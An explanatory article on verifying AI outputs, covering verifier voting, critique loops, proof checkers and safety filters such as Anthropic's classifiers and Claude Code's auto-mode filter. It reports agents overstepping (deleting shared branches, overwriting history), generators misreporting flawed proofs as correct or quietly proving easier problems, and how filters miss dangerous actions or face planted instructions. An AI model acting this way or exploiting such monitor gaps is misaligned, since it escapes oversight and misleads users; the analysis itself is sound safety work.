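| At least one of three | 99.9% | 27.1% | 4% |
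| Majority of three | 97.2% | 2.8% | 26% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.1% | 88% |

The calls are not independent, because a wrong answer that looks convincing on the first call will often look convincing on the second. Unanimity is therefore less effective than it looks here, where it seems to stop nearly all the wrong answers while rejecting about a quarter of the right ones. In the extreme case, 10% of the wrong answers pass on every call and the rest never do. The false acceptance rate is then 10% under every rule, regardless of the number of calls.

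Repeated calls can even make things worse. Suppose, in that extreme case, that each right answer has a 90% chance of passing each call, independently of the other calls. If an answer must pass all eight calls, only 43% of the right answers get through, along with the same 10% of the wrong ones, so the ceiling on the hard task falls from about 8% to about 4%.

Iyengar gives the exact condition for a majority vote. Let T₁ and F₁ be the shares of right and wrong answers that pass with one call, and Tₖ and Fₖ the shares that pass with k calls. The repeated calls raise the ceiling if and only if

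Fₖ/F₁ < Tₖ/T₁

Voting raises the ceiling only if it multiplies the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a smaller factor than that of right answers. The same condition applies to the other two rules, because the ceiling depends on the verifier only through the ratio f/t. False acceptances can therefore increase without lowering the ceiling, as long as true acceptances increase by a larger factor.

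He tested the condition on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, comparing one call to the checker with a majority vote of nine calls. On MATH-500, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.05, and the share of right answers accepted rose from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.03. The extra calls therefore narrowly failed to meet the condition, and the measured success rate hardly moved. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of right ones by 7%. With 64 answers to choose from, the success rate rose by 4.8 points.

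The two benchmarks differ in how widely the judges agreed on wrong answers. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judge models, so a majority vote confirmed the mistake. Each call in this experiment went to one of the eight judges at random. Calls to a single model would probably agree even more, so repeating them would help less.

### Pessimistic verification

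Kong and colleagues grade proofs with the unanimity rule, which they call "pessimistic verification". Their verifier, a model they trained on about 2,000 expert annotations, reads each proof eight times, and the proof passes only if the verifier accepts it every time. The reasoning is that a flaw in a difficult proof is often subtle enough that the verifier will find it in only some readings, so one reading that finds a real flaw should outweigh seven that miss it.

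On 94 proofs held out of training, the rule lowered the false acceptance rate from 23.0% to 15.0%, while the share of valid proofs accepted fell only slightly, from 81.4% to 79.4%. Both changes would have been much larger if the eight readings were independent: the rule would then have accepted almost no invalid proofs, but only about 19% of the valid ones. The verifier evidently repeats most of its verdicts, right and wrong, so the rule rejects few additional valid proofs but also catches only some of the invalid ones that a single reading accepts.

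The tradeoff was still worthwhile. False acceptances fell by about a third and true acceptances by only 2 to 3%, so the rule meets the condition for a higher ceiling. With a generator that is right 20% of the time, the ceiling would rise from about 47% to 57%. But the sample is small, and the verifier was trained for this one task.

### The price of checking more strictly

A strict verifier lowers the success rate most when there is only one attempt. With N = 1 the success rate is pt, which can't be higher than p, the rate without a verifier. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, Iyengar found that an agent solved 32.5% of the issues in one attempt, but only 25.1% after a language model filtered its solutions. The filter rejected more than a fifth of the correct solutions, and there was no second attempt to replace them. It also withheld wrong solutions, a benefit that the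 success rate doesn't measure. Iyengar's method for choosing the threshold used no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

More attempts can make up for false rejections, but they take more computation. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) shows that a system that samples until the verifier accepts needs 1/s tries on average, where s is the probability that the verifier accepts a given attempt. With the verifier from the first table, that is about four tries on the easy task and nine on the hard one. The generator is right only once in a hundred attempts on the hard task, so a system that stops after about nine has usually accepted a wrong answer. If three independent verifier calls all had to accept, the hard task would take about 121 tries on average, and every accepted answer would need three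 calls.

With a fixed budget, extra judge calls also leave less money for new answers. When Iyengar priced a judge call the same as a new answer, nine calls per answer was never the best split. Its success rate was 1.7 points below that of the best split on MATH-500 and 3.8 points below on GPQA, even though extra calls did help on GPQA. One call per answer was nearly the best split on MATH-500 but fell 2.6 points short on GPQA.

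A system can stop sampling once the checker accepts an answer, because further samples can't improve the chance that the returned answer is right. In simulations on programming contest problems, this saved between 5% and 25% of the budget with about the same success rate.

No fixed rule worked well in every setting Iyengar tried. He instead proposes labelling a small sample of answers as right or wrong, measuring how often the generator succeeds and the verifier errs, and using the formula to divide the budget. On new tasks, the best version of this method came within about 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight. But the sample has to come from the generator the system will use, and someone has to know which of its answers are right. Systems that choose the highest-scoring answer instead of using a yes-or-no verdict need a different calculation, because their results depend on how often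 the answers with the very highest scores are right.

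## Critique and revision

Best-of-N can only return an answer that the generator has already written, whereas a loop of critique and revision is meant to improve the answer. The reviser uses the critique to decide what to change. The new version may be better than anything the generator would have written by starting again, but it may also be worse than the original draft. A mistaken critique can lead the reviser to turn a good draft into a bad one, while a checker that wrongly rejects one of many samples removes only that candidate.

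In each round, the reviser rewrites the draft in answer to the critique, and a stopping rule then ends the loop or sends the new version back to the critic. (Critiques can also go to a person, as with OpenAI's CriticGPT.)

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of rounds, which sends good drafts to the reviser as often as bad ones. A loop can instead stop as soon as the critic finds no fault. This leaves good drafts unrevised if the critic recognises them, but any wrong draft it accepts becomes the final answer. Designers often set a maximum number of rounds as well, since a strict critic may never accept a draft. They then have to choose what the system returns at the limit, such as the last version, an earlier one with a higher score, or nothing.

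### In training and at run time

Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) uses critique and revision to produce training data. A model first answers a prompt meant to draw out harmful text. A program picks a principle at random from a written list, the "constitution", and the model criticises its answer against that principle and rewrites it. After one or more such rounds, Anthropic fine-tunes the model, training it further on the revised answers so that it writes such answers directly. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. Anthropic uses these choices, in place of human labels for harmlessness, to train a reward model, whose scores guide further training of the fine-tuned model.

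The finished model answers in a single pass, so the critique and revision loop runs only during training. Some revisions can be bad, as long as the revised answers are better on average. But if the critic regularly overlooks a type of fault, that fault stays in the training data and the model may learn it.

Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023) critiques and revises a draft while the user waits. *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam's 2026 review of methods for improving generated code, explains that a single model alternates between two prompts, one for feedback on the draft and one for a rewrite that uses the feedback. An average improvement is less reassuring here, because each user receives a single revision, which may be good or bad.

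### When another round helps

Suppose each round spoils a share b of the right answers and repairs a share c of the wrong ones. If a share a of the answers is right before the round, the share that is right afterwards is

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)c

Over repeated rounds, accuracy approaches c/(b + c), whatever its starting value. When b + c is less than 1, each round multiplies the distance from this limit by 1 − b − c. With b = 0.1 and c = 0.3, the limit is 75%, and each round removes 40% of the remaining distance.

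| Rounds | System that starts at 90% | System that starts at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 40% |
| 1 | 84% | 54% |
| 2 | 80% | 62% |
| 3 | 78% | 67% |
| Limit | 75% | 75% |

Out of 100 answers from the better system, the first round makes 9 of the 90 right answers wrong and corrects only 3 of the 10 wrong ones. The same loop can therefore help a weak generator but harm a strong one. If a generator is right 90% of the time, a round improves accuracy only if the share of wrong answers it corrects is more than nine times the share of right answers it makes wrong.

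If the loop revises only drafts known to be wrong, b is zero and accuracy can't fall. An experiment that uses the correct answers to decide when to stop therefore makes self-correction look better than it would be in use, where nobody has those answers.

### Models that correct themselves

The best-known negative result comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. According to Kadam's summary, models had difficulty correcting their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made it worse. A later survey by Kamoi and colleagues concluded that self-correction works mainly with reliable feedback from outside the model, and that many positive reports depended on unfair evaluations.

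Those conclusions may not carry over fully to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer and already criticise and revise their drafts along the way. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Precise but Uncoupled*, provide some evidence from one such model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They gave it 4,181 competition mathematics problems in four arrangements:

- The model answers once.
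- The model answers alone but can try again after a wrong submission.
- One copy plans, another solves, and a third reviews the answer before submission and can send it back.
- Three copies discuss a shared answer and must all approve it before submission.

An evaluator, also gpt-oss-120b, marked each submitted answer using reference material. In all arrangements except the first, a wrong answer led to another attempt, up to a fixed limit.

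| Arrangement | Right on first submission | Right after all attempts | Tokens (word fragments) per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 56.8% | 56.8% | 18,000 |
| One model with retries | 57.4% | 78.8% | 48,000 |
| Planner, solver and reviewer | 72.8% | 85.2% | 400,000 |
| Discussion among three | 78.6% | 89.2% | 616,000 |

The single model gained 21 points from its retries. It retried only answers known to be wrong, so it never revised a right one. The second attempt repaired 37% of the failures, while all later attempts together repaired only about 21% of the remaining failures. The formula above assumes a constant c, so it will usually overestimate the gains from later rounds, when the easier mistakes are already gone.

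The first submissions are better evidence about self-correction, because no evaluator had judged any work yet. Adding a planner and a reviewer raised the share of correct first submissions from 57% to 73%, although every role used the same model and none had the answer. Critique without outside feedback can evidently accompany large gains on hard problems. On the two easiest of the benchmark's ten difficulty levels, the extra roles added at most about two points.

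But the arrangement with a reviewer used about eight times as many tokens as the single model with retries. Yang and colleagues did not test whether the single model would have improved as much if it had used that many tokens to generate more answers and take a majority vote. Part of the gain from the arrangement with a reviewer could also come from the planner.

### Code, where tools can supply the critique

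Programs are a good test of outside feedback because test suites, profilers (which measure where a program spends its time) and static analysers (which look for suspicious patterns without running the code) can produce a critique. Kadam reviewed 628 studies of ways to make generated code more readable, faster or more secure, and found that self-refinement worked when tests or tools supported the critique. In one study, GPT-4o revised Python code over ten rounds. In each round, the system annotated the code with a few warnings from two static analysers, and it kept a revision only if a combined score, which included test results, did not fall. The share of programs with security warnings fell from 45% to 13%, and the share that passed the tests rose from 37% to 47%.

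Revision can help or hurt depending on how detailed the feedback is. CodeLlama-70B's revised programs ran 9.6% faster when it received a time and memory profile for each line, but took 51.9% longer when it received only the totals. A plain Self-Refine prompt with no measurements also made the programs slower. Totals don't show which lines are slow, so the reviser has to guess what to change.

Vague requests can also do damage. In another study, researchers asked GPT-4o to improve ten secure C and Java programs over 40 rounds, and critical vulnerabilities had already risen by 37.6% after five. The sample is small and GPT-4o is an old model, but the result fits the formula, because a secure program has little to repair and nearly every change that affects its security makes it worse.

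An automatic gate doesn't necessarily prevent this. In a third study, adding a static analyser as a gate raised the rate of hidden security damage from 12.5% to 20.8%. The analyser's rules detected suspicious code but missed cases where a revision removed a defensive check. Park and colleagues found the same weakness when they asked models to identify missing premises.

Kadam also ran his own comparison on four models, including Claude Opus 5.5, and gave each technique the same number of model calls (4, 8 or 16). He compared self-refinement and a separate reviewer with best-of-N, which used an analyser to help choose the program. On measures it had not used to make that choice, best-of-N did as well or better in at least 13 of 16 comparisons. A loop that returned the analyser's warnings to the model produced code with fewer warnings than best-of-N did. But a judge model rated the loop's code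 lower for every model, so the reviser seems to have removed warnings in ways that made the code worse overall.

He then tested 66 published techniques of all kinds on one model, Gemma 4 31B. By point estimate, 51 of them improved on a single attempt, but only one clearly beat best-of-N on its main target, about as many as chance would produce. Much of the benefit that papers attribute to critique may therefore come from extra computation. A team that already has a good way to select programs should compare a critique loop with drawing more samples before adopting the loop.

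### Critiques that the reviser ignores

A correct critique improves nothing unless the reviser acts on it. The repair rate c in the formula is really a product of three shares:

c = (wrong drafts that the critic faults) × (faulted drafts that the reviser changes) × (changes that produce a right answer)

If the critic flags 80% of wrong drafts, the reviser changes a third of those, and half of the changes correct the draft, then c, the share of wrong drafts that get corrected, is about 13%. A critic that flagged every wrong draft would raise c only to about 17%, while a reviser that acted on every critique would raise it to 40%.

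Yang and colleagues found a gap of this kind between the pipeline with a reviewer and the three-way discussion. About 86% of the reviewer's warnings pointed to a real error, compared with 64% in the discussion. But a useful critique changed the next answer 33.6% of the time in the pipeline and 93.5% in the discussion. In one case, the reviewer wrote out a corrected answer, but the pipeline submitted the old one.

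| Fate of wrong first drafts | Pipeline with reviewer | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired | 11.0% | 25.7% |
| Changed, but still wrong | 40.2% | 48.1% |
| Critique neglected | 48.8% | 26.2% |

Some of this difference comes from the rules. In the discussion, all three participants have to approve the answer, so an objection is hard to ignore. In the pipeline, the reviewer's comments are advisory, so the solver can acknowledge them and still keep its answer.

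Ignoring critiques can also help, because some of them are wrong. When the reviewer faulted a right answer, the pipeline kept the answer 92% of the time, compared with 71% for the discussion. The discussion still seems to produce a larger net gain in right answers. Yang and colleagues report that critique led to a repair in 5.1% of cases in the pipeline and 28.6% in the discussion. If those rates apply to every correct warning, 100 warnings produce about 4 repairs in the pipeline and 18 in the discussion. False alarms could spoil at most 1 right answer in the pipeline and 10 in the discussion.

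Requiring the solver to respond to each critique lowered final accuracy from 85.2% to 82.5%. The solver wrote the acknowledgement but changed its answer after only 17.5% of useful critiques, less often than in the original pipeline. Yang and colleagues also tried putting the critique directly into the text that the solver was working from, and accuracy rose to 86.3%. They take this as a sign that direct presentation helps the solver act on criticism, but the evidence is mixed. The solver changed its answer after 22.7% of useful critiques, which is more than with forced acknowledgement but still less than in the original pipeline, so something other than the solver's response to useful critiques must account for at least part of the gain.

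In a smaller test with Google's Gemma 3 27B, the pipeline's reviewer again raised fewer false alarms. Its useful critiques changed the answer only 9% of the time, compared with 74% in the discussion. However, the arrangements' accuracy ranking changed, so how often useful critiques change the answer doesn't by itself predict which system solves the most problems.

Microsoft's Critique uses Claude both to review the report and to write the new version. This avoids a handover between critic and reviser, but it also means that no separate reviser can reject a mistaken criticism before it reaches the final text. Where the two roles are separate, it is easy to record how often a critique changes the output. That would show whether the reviser is failing to act on critiques, which the critic's accuracy doesn't measure.

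### Training a critic of proofs

The most developed critique-and-revision loops are for mathematical proofs. A proof in ordinary language can run to many pages, and a single wrong step can invalidate it. Open problems have no reference answer to compare a proof with, but mathematicians can still judge the result, though this takes them a long time.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, first trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and then score it. They collected about 17,500 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of these. The mathematicians gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one. The researchers trained the verifier by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and the training makes the highly rewarded ones more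 likely. The reward was 1 minus the difference between the verifier's score and the mathematicians'.

The verifier can earn the full reward by correctly scoring a flawed proof at 0, even if it invents the fault. A reviser that followed such a critique would try to fix a step that was already correct. Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians grade the critiques as well, and trained a second model, the "meta-verifier", to judge whether the faults in a critique exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The average grade of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed equally accurate. But the meta-verifier gave those grades after the verifier had been trained to earn them, so some of the rise may come from critiques that earn high grades without describing real faults more accurately.

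Checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, because the report already points to the step in question. Shao and colleagues used this to label new training proofs automatically. The verifier read each proof many times, and a reported fault counted only if most of several meta-verifications confirmed it. A proof with enough confirmed reports received the lowest score any of them gave, and a proof with no confirmed faults in any reading received 1. Unclear cases were discarded or sent to mathematicians. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human marking, and its labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks.

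The verifier then served as the reward model for a proof generator. When Shao and colleagues asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They changed the reward to make honesty worthwhile:

reward = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment)

The verifier scores the proof. The quality of the self-assessment depends on how close the generator's own score is to the verifier's and whether the faults it lists are real. A generator that rates a fatally flawed proof as perfect gets 0, and one that describes the flaws accurately gets 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment gets 1. The generator therefore scores highest by finding and fixing its own mistakes before it finishes.

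After this training, the model could run the loop by itself. It wrote a proof and an assessment, then revised the proof with both as input, until it gave itself a perfect score or reached a limit of at most eight versions. On 31 problems from the shortlist for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the average quality of the final proofs rose substantially as the limit increased. Selecting proofs by the model's own scores also gave better proofs than the average. Shao and colleagues measured both effects with their own verifier, so these results are weaker evidence than human marks would be.

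The most demanding test used human marks. For each contest problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. In each round of revision, it selected the 64 best proofs and paired each with 8 critiques of that proof, giving priority to those that reported faults. It then wrote one revised proof from each pair. The process stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds. Mathematicians then marked the proof with the highest score.

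| Contest | Problems | Result according to the mathematicians |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 6 | 5 solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 6 | 4 solved, part of another |
| Putnam Competition 2024 | 12 | 11 solved, the last with minor errors |

The model scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human score that year was 90. Its proofs for the problems it solved passed all 64 checks, and on the others it usually identified real faults in its own work. This is good evidence that a trained model can recognise when it has failed, at least in contest mathematics. But the evidence covers only 24 problems, and the same model wrote the proofs and checked them. When Kong and colleagues had a verifier read each proof eight times, the verifier mostly repeated its own mistakes, so 64 passes from one model are much weaker evidence than 64 independent checks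 would be.

### Checkers that don't see the working

Systems for research mathematics usually deliberately give the critic less information. Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which runs on a version of the company's Gemini Deep Think model, has a generator, a verifier and a reviser that work in a loop. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar system, Rethlas, in which the generator also revises.

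The generator in Rethlas keeps its notes from one round to the next, including examples, counterexamples and failed approaches. The verifier starts afresh each time, with only the finished proof and the references. It returns a list of critical errors, a list of gaps and some hints for repair. The loop stops only when both lists are empty. Liu (2026), one of the system's developers, compares this in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* to peer review at journals, where the author remembers every idea that led to the proof and the referee judges only what is on the page.

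An, Ye and colleagues (2026) reached the same design in *QED* after running into problems with how proofs were checked. When one session of a model wrote a proof and then checked it, the model tended to accept its own argument. Using separate sessions of the same model helped less than they had hoped, because the checker still missed subtle flaws in that model's proofs. A checker also became less thorough when it had too many things to look for, so the team divided the work into stages.

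QED's checker first compares the claim the proof establishes with the original problem, word by word. It does this because the generator sometimes changed the problem, for example by adding an assumption or proving only a special case, and then proved the easier version correctly. The checker next looks up every citation to see whether the source exists and contains the quoted theorem. It also checks that the parts of the argument fit together and cover the whole problem. Only proofs that pass all these checks go to a second checker, which examines each step.

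The generators also tended to write "clearly" at the crucial step instead of proving it, while explaining routine steps at length. QED therefore requires the generator to mark each difficult original step and give every detail there. The checker looks for vague language inside the marked passages and for difficult steps outside them. The marks make omissions easier to find because they show where the full argument should be.

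In QED's mode for harder problems, when a proof fails, another agent decides how much to redo. It can ask for a new proof, a revised plan, or an entirely new plan, with a limit on each. An and colleagues added this because the generator tended to abandon a promising approach at the first difficulty. On two probability problems, the simple loop kept changing strategy and never produced more than 10 pages. With separate planning, the accepted proofs ran to 20 and 15 pages.

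QED can use several companies' models at once, but a single model filled all the roles in each successful run, so QED's results don't depend on having a checker from another company. Separate sessions and detailed instructions seem to have been enough here, though An and colleagues tested the parts of the design on only two of the problems.

### What mathematicians found in the accepted proofs

An and colleagues collected 18 unsolved research problems from specialists, each with a solution that would be worth publishing. They ran QED on the problems without human guidance, and it solved five at a cost of about $50 to $1,000 each. The specialists confirmed that the solutions were correct and new, and judged three comparable to work in established specialist journals.

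GPT-5.5 checked 214 candidate proofs across the 18 projects and accepted 17, all of which the specialists also accepted. This is an impressive result from a small sample. Even if the 17 proofs were independent, the result would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 16% among accepted proofs. They probably aren't independent, since the system solved only a few of the projects.

An and colleagues call this a false positive rate of 0 out of 17. The false acceptance rate instead divides by the number of wrong proofs the checker saw. If all 197 rejected proofs were wrong, the checker accepted no wrong proofs, and the underlying rate is probably below 2%. But An and colleagues don't report how many of the rejected proofs were right. A checker can avoid accepting wrong proofs by rejecting nearly everything, and QED may have rejected some correct ones. That could be a reasonable choice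 for research, because a specialist's time is expensive and the system can try again.

Humans have judged the other systems less systematically. Rethlas solved an open problem in commutative algebra that D. D. Anderson had posed in 2014, and Ju and colleagues used a second system to translate the proof into Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. On a question about algebraic groups, Rethlas produced a correct proof in 44 minutes, while GPT-5.5 Pro on its own gave a wrong one. In another case that Liu reports, Rethlas wrote bad drafts in three separate runs, and its verifier rejected all of them, so it returned no solution.

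The proof about algebraic groups contained a citation mistake that the verifier missed, even though it had been instructed to check for such mistakes. Rethlas must quote the full statement of every theorem it cites, but the theorem it needed was in a copyrighted book. The generator instead cited a freely available survey, whose version of the theorem left out the part the proof relied on. The theorem itself was true, so the mistake was easy to correct.

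Aletheia solved four open problems in a study of 700 questions from mathematician Paul Erdős's collection. Most of the assessors accepted six of its answers in First Proof, a set of ten unpublished results from mathematicians' current research. Both figures depend partly on how many of the problems the generator could solve, so neither is an error rate for Aletheia's verifier.

Liu and his colleagues found that the verifiers in their larger systems occasionally accepted false results, which later steps built on. They developed a stricter checker, OSVerify, that uses the same idea as the meta-verifier. One agent breaks a proof into parts and lists possible errors. Another examines each possible error separately and decides whether it is real and serious. The next table compares OSVerify with simpler checks by gpt-oss-120b, with every method set to reject at most 5% of valid proofs.

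| Invalid proofs accepted | Putnam problems | Hard2Verify | First Proof problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judgement | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| Vote among 16 judgements | 62% | 31% | 64% |
| OSVerify | 30% | 15% | 42% |
| OSVerify with a specially trained second agent | 10% | 17% | 38% |

The 100% entries mean that a single judgement could meet the limit only by accepting every proof. Each set had between 35 and 50 valid proofs, so the limit allowed only one or two wrongful rejections, and the exact percentages are uncertain. The developers chose a fairly weak model to imitate problems at the edge of a checker's ability. Even the best version accepted more than a third of the invalid proofs of research results.

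With stronger models, OSVerify has found errors that other checks missed. It found a substantial mistake in each of eleven mathematics preprints that OpenAI had released after internal review. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions still held after revision. Twelve rounds of checking by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 55 years. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found an error and suggested corrections for the three places it affected.

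## Filters that block or release outputs and actions

A filter on a chatbot or a programming agent has a few seconds at most to judge each output, whereas a proof checker can take hours over one argument. The filter must also judge a constant stream of outputs, nearly all harmless. The time and compute used by each check therefore matter a great deal, and a false rejection rate that would be excellent in a proof checker can cause thousands of needless refusals a day on a busy service.

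### What a filter reads

Companies usually call their filters "classifiers". An input filter reads the user's request before the model answers, so blocking a request also saves the compute needed to write an answer. An output filter reads the answer. An exchange filter reads the answer together with the request, which helps because many answers are hard to judge alone. For example, "Heat it gently for two hours" could come from a recipe or from instructions for making something dangerous.

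Chatbots display an answer while they are still writing it, so a filter that checked only the finished answer would delay what users see. Output and exchange filters can instead score the unfinished answer as it grows, and the system cuts it off once the score passes a threshold, though the user may already have read part of it.

A filter can use much less compute than the model it checks, partly because it returns only a score or a single word, while the generator may write hundreds of words. Its task is also narrower. A filter that screens for help with weapons doesn't have to check whether the chemistry in an answer is right, so a small model trained for the purpose may be good enough. The weak checkers in earlier sections missed subtle errors of reasoning, but a prohibited subject is probably easier to recognise.

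### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents filters that Anthropic built to keep its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. As in Constitutional AI, the work starts from a written list of rules, which here covers permitted subjects, such as high-school chemistry, and prohibited ones, such as how to acquire restricted chemicals.

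A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for every category on the list. Other steps translate and rephrase these texts to make them more varied, and the researchers add a stock of harmless text. They then fine-tune smaller language models on the collection to tell permitted text from prohibited text. When a new danger appears, they can change the rules and generate new training data. The permitted categories are essential because they train the filter not to block everything that mentions chemistry.

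The 2025 system had an input filter and an output filter. After each token, the output filter estimated the chance that the complete answer would be harmful. In automated tests, the model with filters refused over 95% of attempts to get prohibited information, compared with 14% without them. The filters increased computation by 23.7% and refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

A filter also depends on the software that acts on its verdict. While testing an early prototype, Sharma and colleagues found that a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter flagged an answer.

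In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the system in three steps. They first replaced the two filters with a single exchange filter. This took about 50% more compute, because a larger model now read the answers.

They then put a smaller filter in front of it. The small filter reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to the larger one, which makes the decision. A false alarm at the first stage costs some computation but doesn't cause a refusal, so the first stage can be both cheap and overcautious. If the first filter costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first escalates a share e, then

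average cost = c₁ + e × c₂

The small filter used about a third as much compute per exchange as the large one and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If the large filter uses 1 unit per exchange, the combined average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, less than half the compute needed to run the large filter on everything. The small filter accounted for more than three quarters of the 0.43 units because it read every exchange.

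The third step almost eliminated the computation needed for the first stage. As a language model writes, it computes a long list of internal numbers, called activations, for each token. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score, so it needs little computation beyond what the model has already done. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate filter with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

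Training such a probe has a complication. The label "harmful" applies to a whole exchange, but the harmful part may come late, and a harmless exchange can start in exactly the same way. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared opening, although nothing in it is harmful yet. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd token couldn't trigger a block. They then weighted the training error at each position t by

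w(t) = exp(z(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z(s)/τ)

where z(t) is the averaged score, τ is a constant that they set to 1, and the sum runs over all positions s. Positions with low scores get almost no weight, so the probe can treat a harmless opening as harmless without a penalty. A confident false alarm gets a large weight, as it should, because a single alarm can cut off the rest of an answer.

In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with a separate filter's score at weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The combination performed better than either part alone, apparently because the probe and the filter agreed less than two separate filters did.

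| System | Computation, compared with the rebuilt 2025 design | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter and output filter | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange filter | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then larger filter | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and filter together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the final system uses about 1% as much computation as the model it guards. This is consistent with the final system using 3.5% as much computation as the original, which used 23.7% as much as the guarded model. The reduction came from newer models and more efficient software as well as the system's design.

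The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% for the 2025 design to 0.05% for the new system. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the 2025 design for their comparison, its refusal rate was 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones. The 0.05% counts all refusals during a month of traffic in December 2025, including any that were justified.

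Paid testers found 13 serious gaps in the rebuilt 2025 design in about 695,000 attempts, and one in the final system in about 198,000. At the rate for the rebuilt design, they would have found about four in 198,000 attempts. The final system may well be harder to get past, but the difference between four and one could be chance.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

Filters on agents check the agents' actions, and most of the dangerous ones come from agents that are trying to help. Anthropic's March 2026 post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of a user who asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a code repository). The agent finds matching branches on the shared server and tries to delete them for everyone.

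Claude Code originally asked the user to approve each command or file change, and users approved 93% of these requests. Auto mode replaces most of these requests with a filter. The filter doesn't check actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files. It also skips edits to files inside the project, because the user can usually review and reverse them. It checks everything else, including system commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

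The filter ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch and has two stages. The first outputs a single token, yes or no, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the same model rereads the same material and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real dangerous actions.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
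|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The system blocks an action only if both stages flag it. A second stage can therefore remove blocks but never add any, which lowers the false rejection rate and raises the false acceptance rate. Let h₁ be the share of harmless actions that the first stage flags, and h₂ the share of those that the second stage also flags. Let d₁ and d₂ be the same shares for dangerous actions. Then

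harmless actions blocked = h₁ × h₂

dangerous actions missed = 1 − d₁ × d₂

Anthropic's figures imply that the second stage clears about 95% of the first stage's false alarms (h₂ ≈ 5%), but also about 11% of the dangerous actions that the first stage had caught (d₂ ≈ 89%). Kong and colleagues' unanimity rule for proofs had the opposite effect, with fewer misses and more false alarms.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how rare dangerous actions are. For illustration, suppose 10 in every 10,000 actions are dangerous.

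| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 9,990 | 849 | 40 |
| Dangerous actions blocked, out of 10 | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Dangerous actions let through | 0.7 | 1.7 |

The second stage prevents about 800 needless blocks but lets one more dangerous action through. Even so, only about 8 of the 48 remaining blocks are justified. A filter can correctly allow 99.6% of harmless actions and still be wrong most of the times it blocks something, because harmless actions far outnumber dangerous ones.

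The 17% is a rough figure because it corresponds to only 9 misses among 52 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. Across that range, between one and three of the ten dangerous actions in the example would get through. (The first stage's 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of cases out of 52, and Anthropic doesn't explain why.) The cases also come only from sessions where an employee rejected the action or somebody flagged it later, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

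In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the filter correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, if a user says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) and the agent overwrites the history of the shared code, the filter has to decide whether the request covered such a drastic step. Anthropic tried changing the instructions to fix this, but every change it found did more harm than good.

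### Why the filter doesn't see the agent's explanations

The filter in auto mode reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's other text because an agent that has decided on an action can also argue persuasively for it, for example by claiming that the user has already approved it. Models also tend to be lenient towards their own actions, which is another reason to exclude that text.

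Anthropic also removes from the filter's input the results of earlier actions, such as the contents of files and web pages, since these may contain text that someone planted to mislead the agent. But if the agent cancels job 123 and the user never mentioned that number, the filter can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

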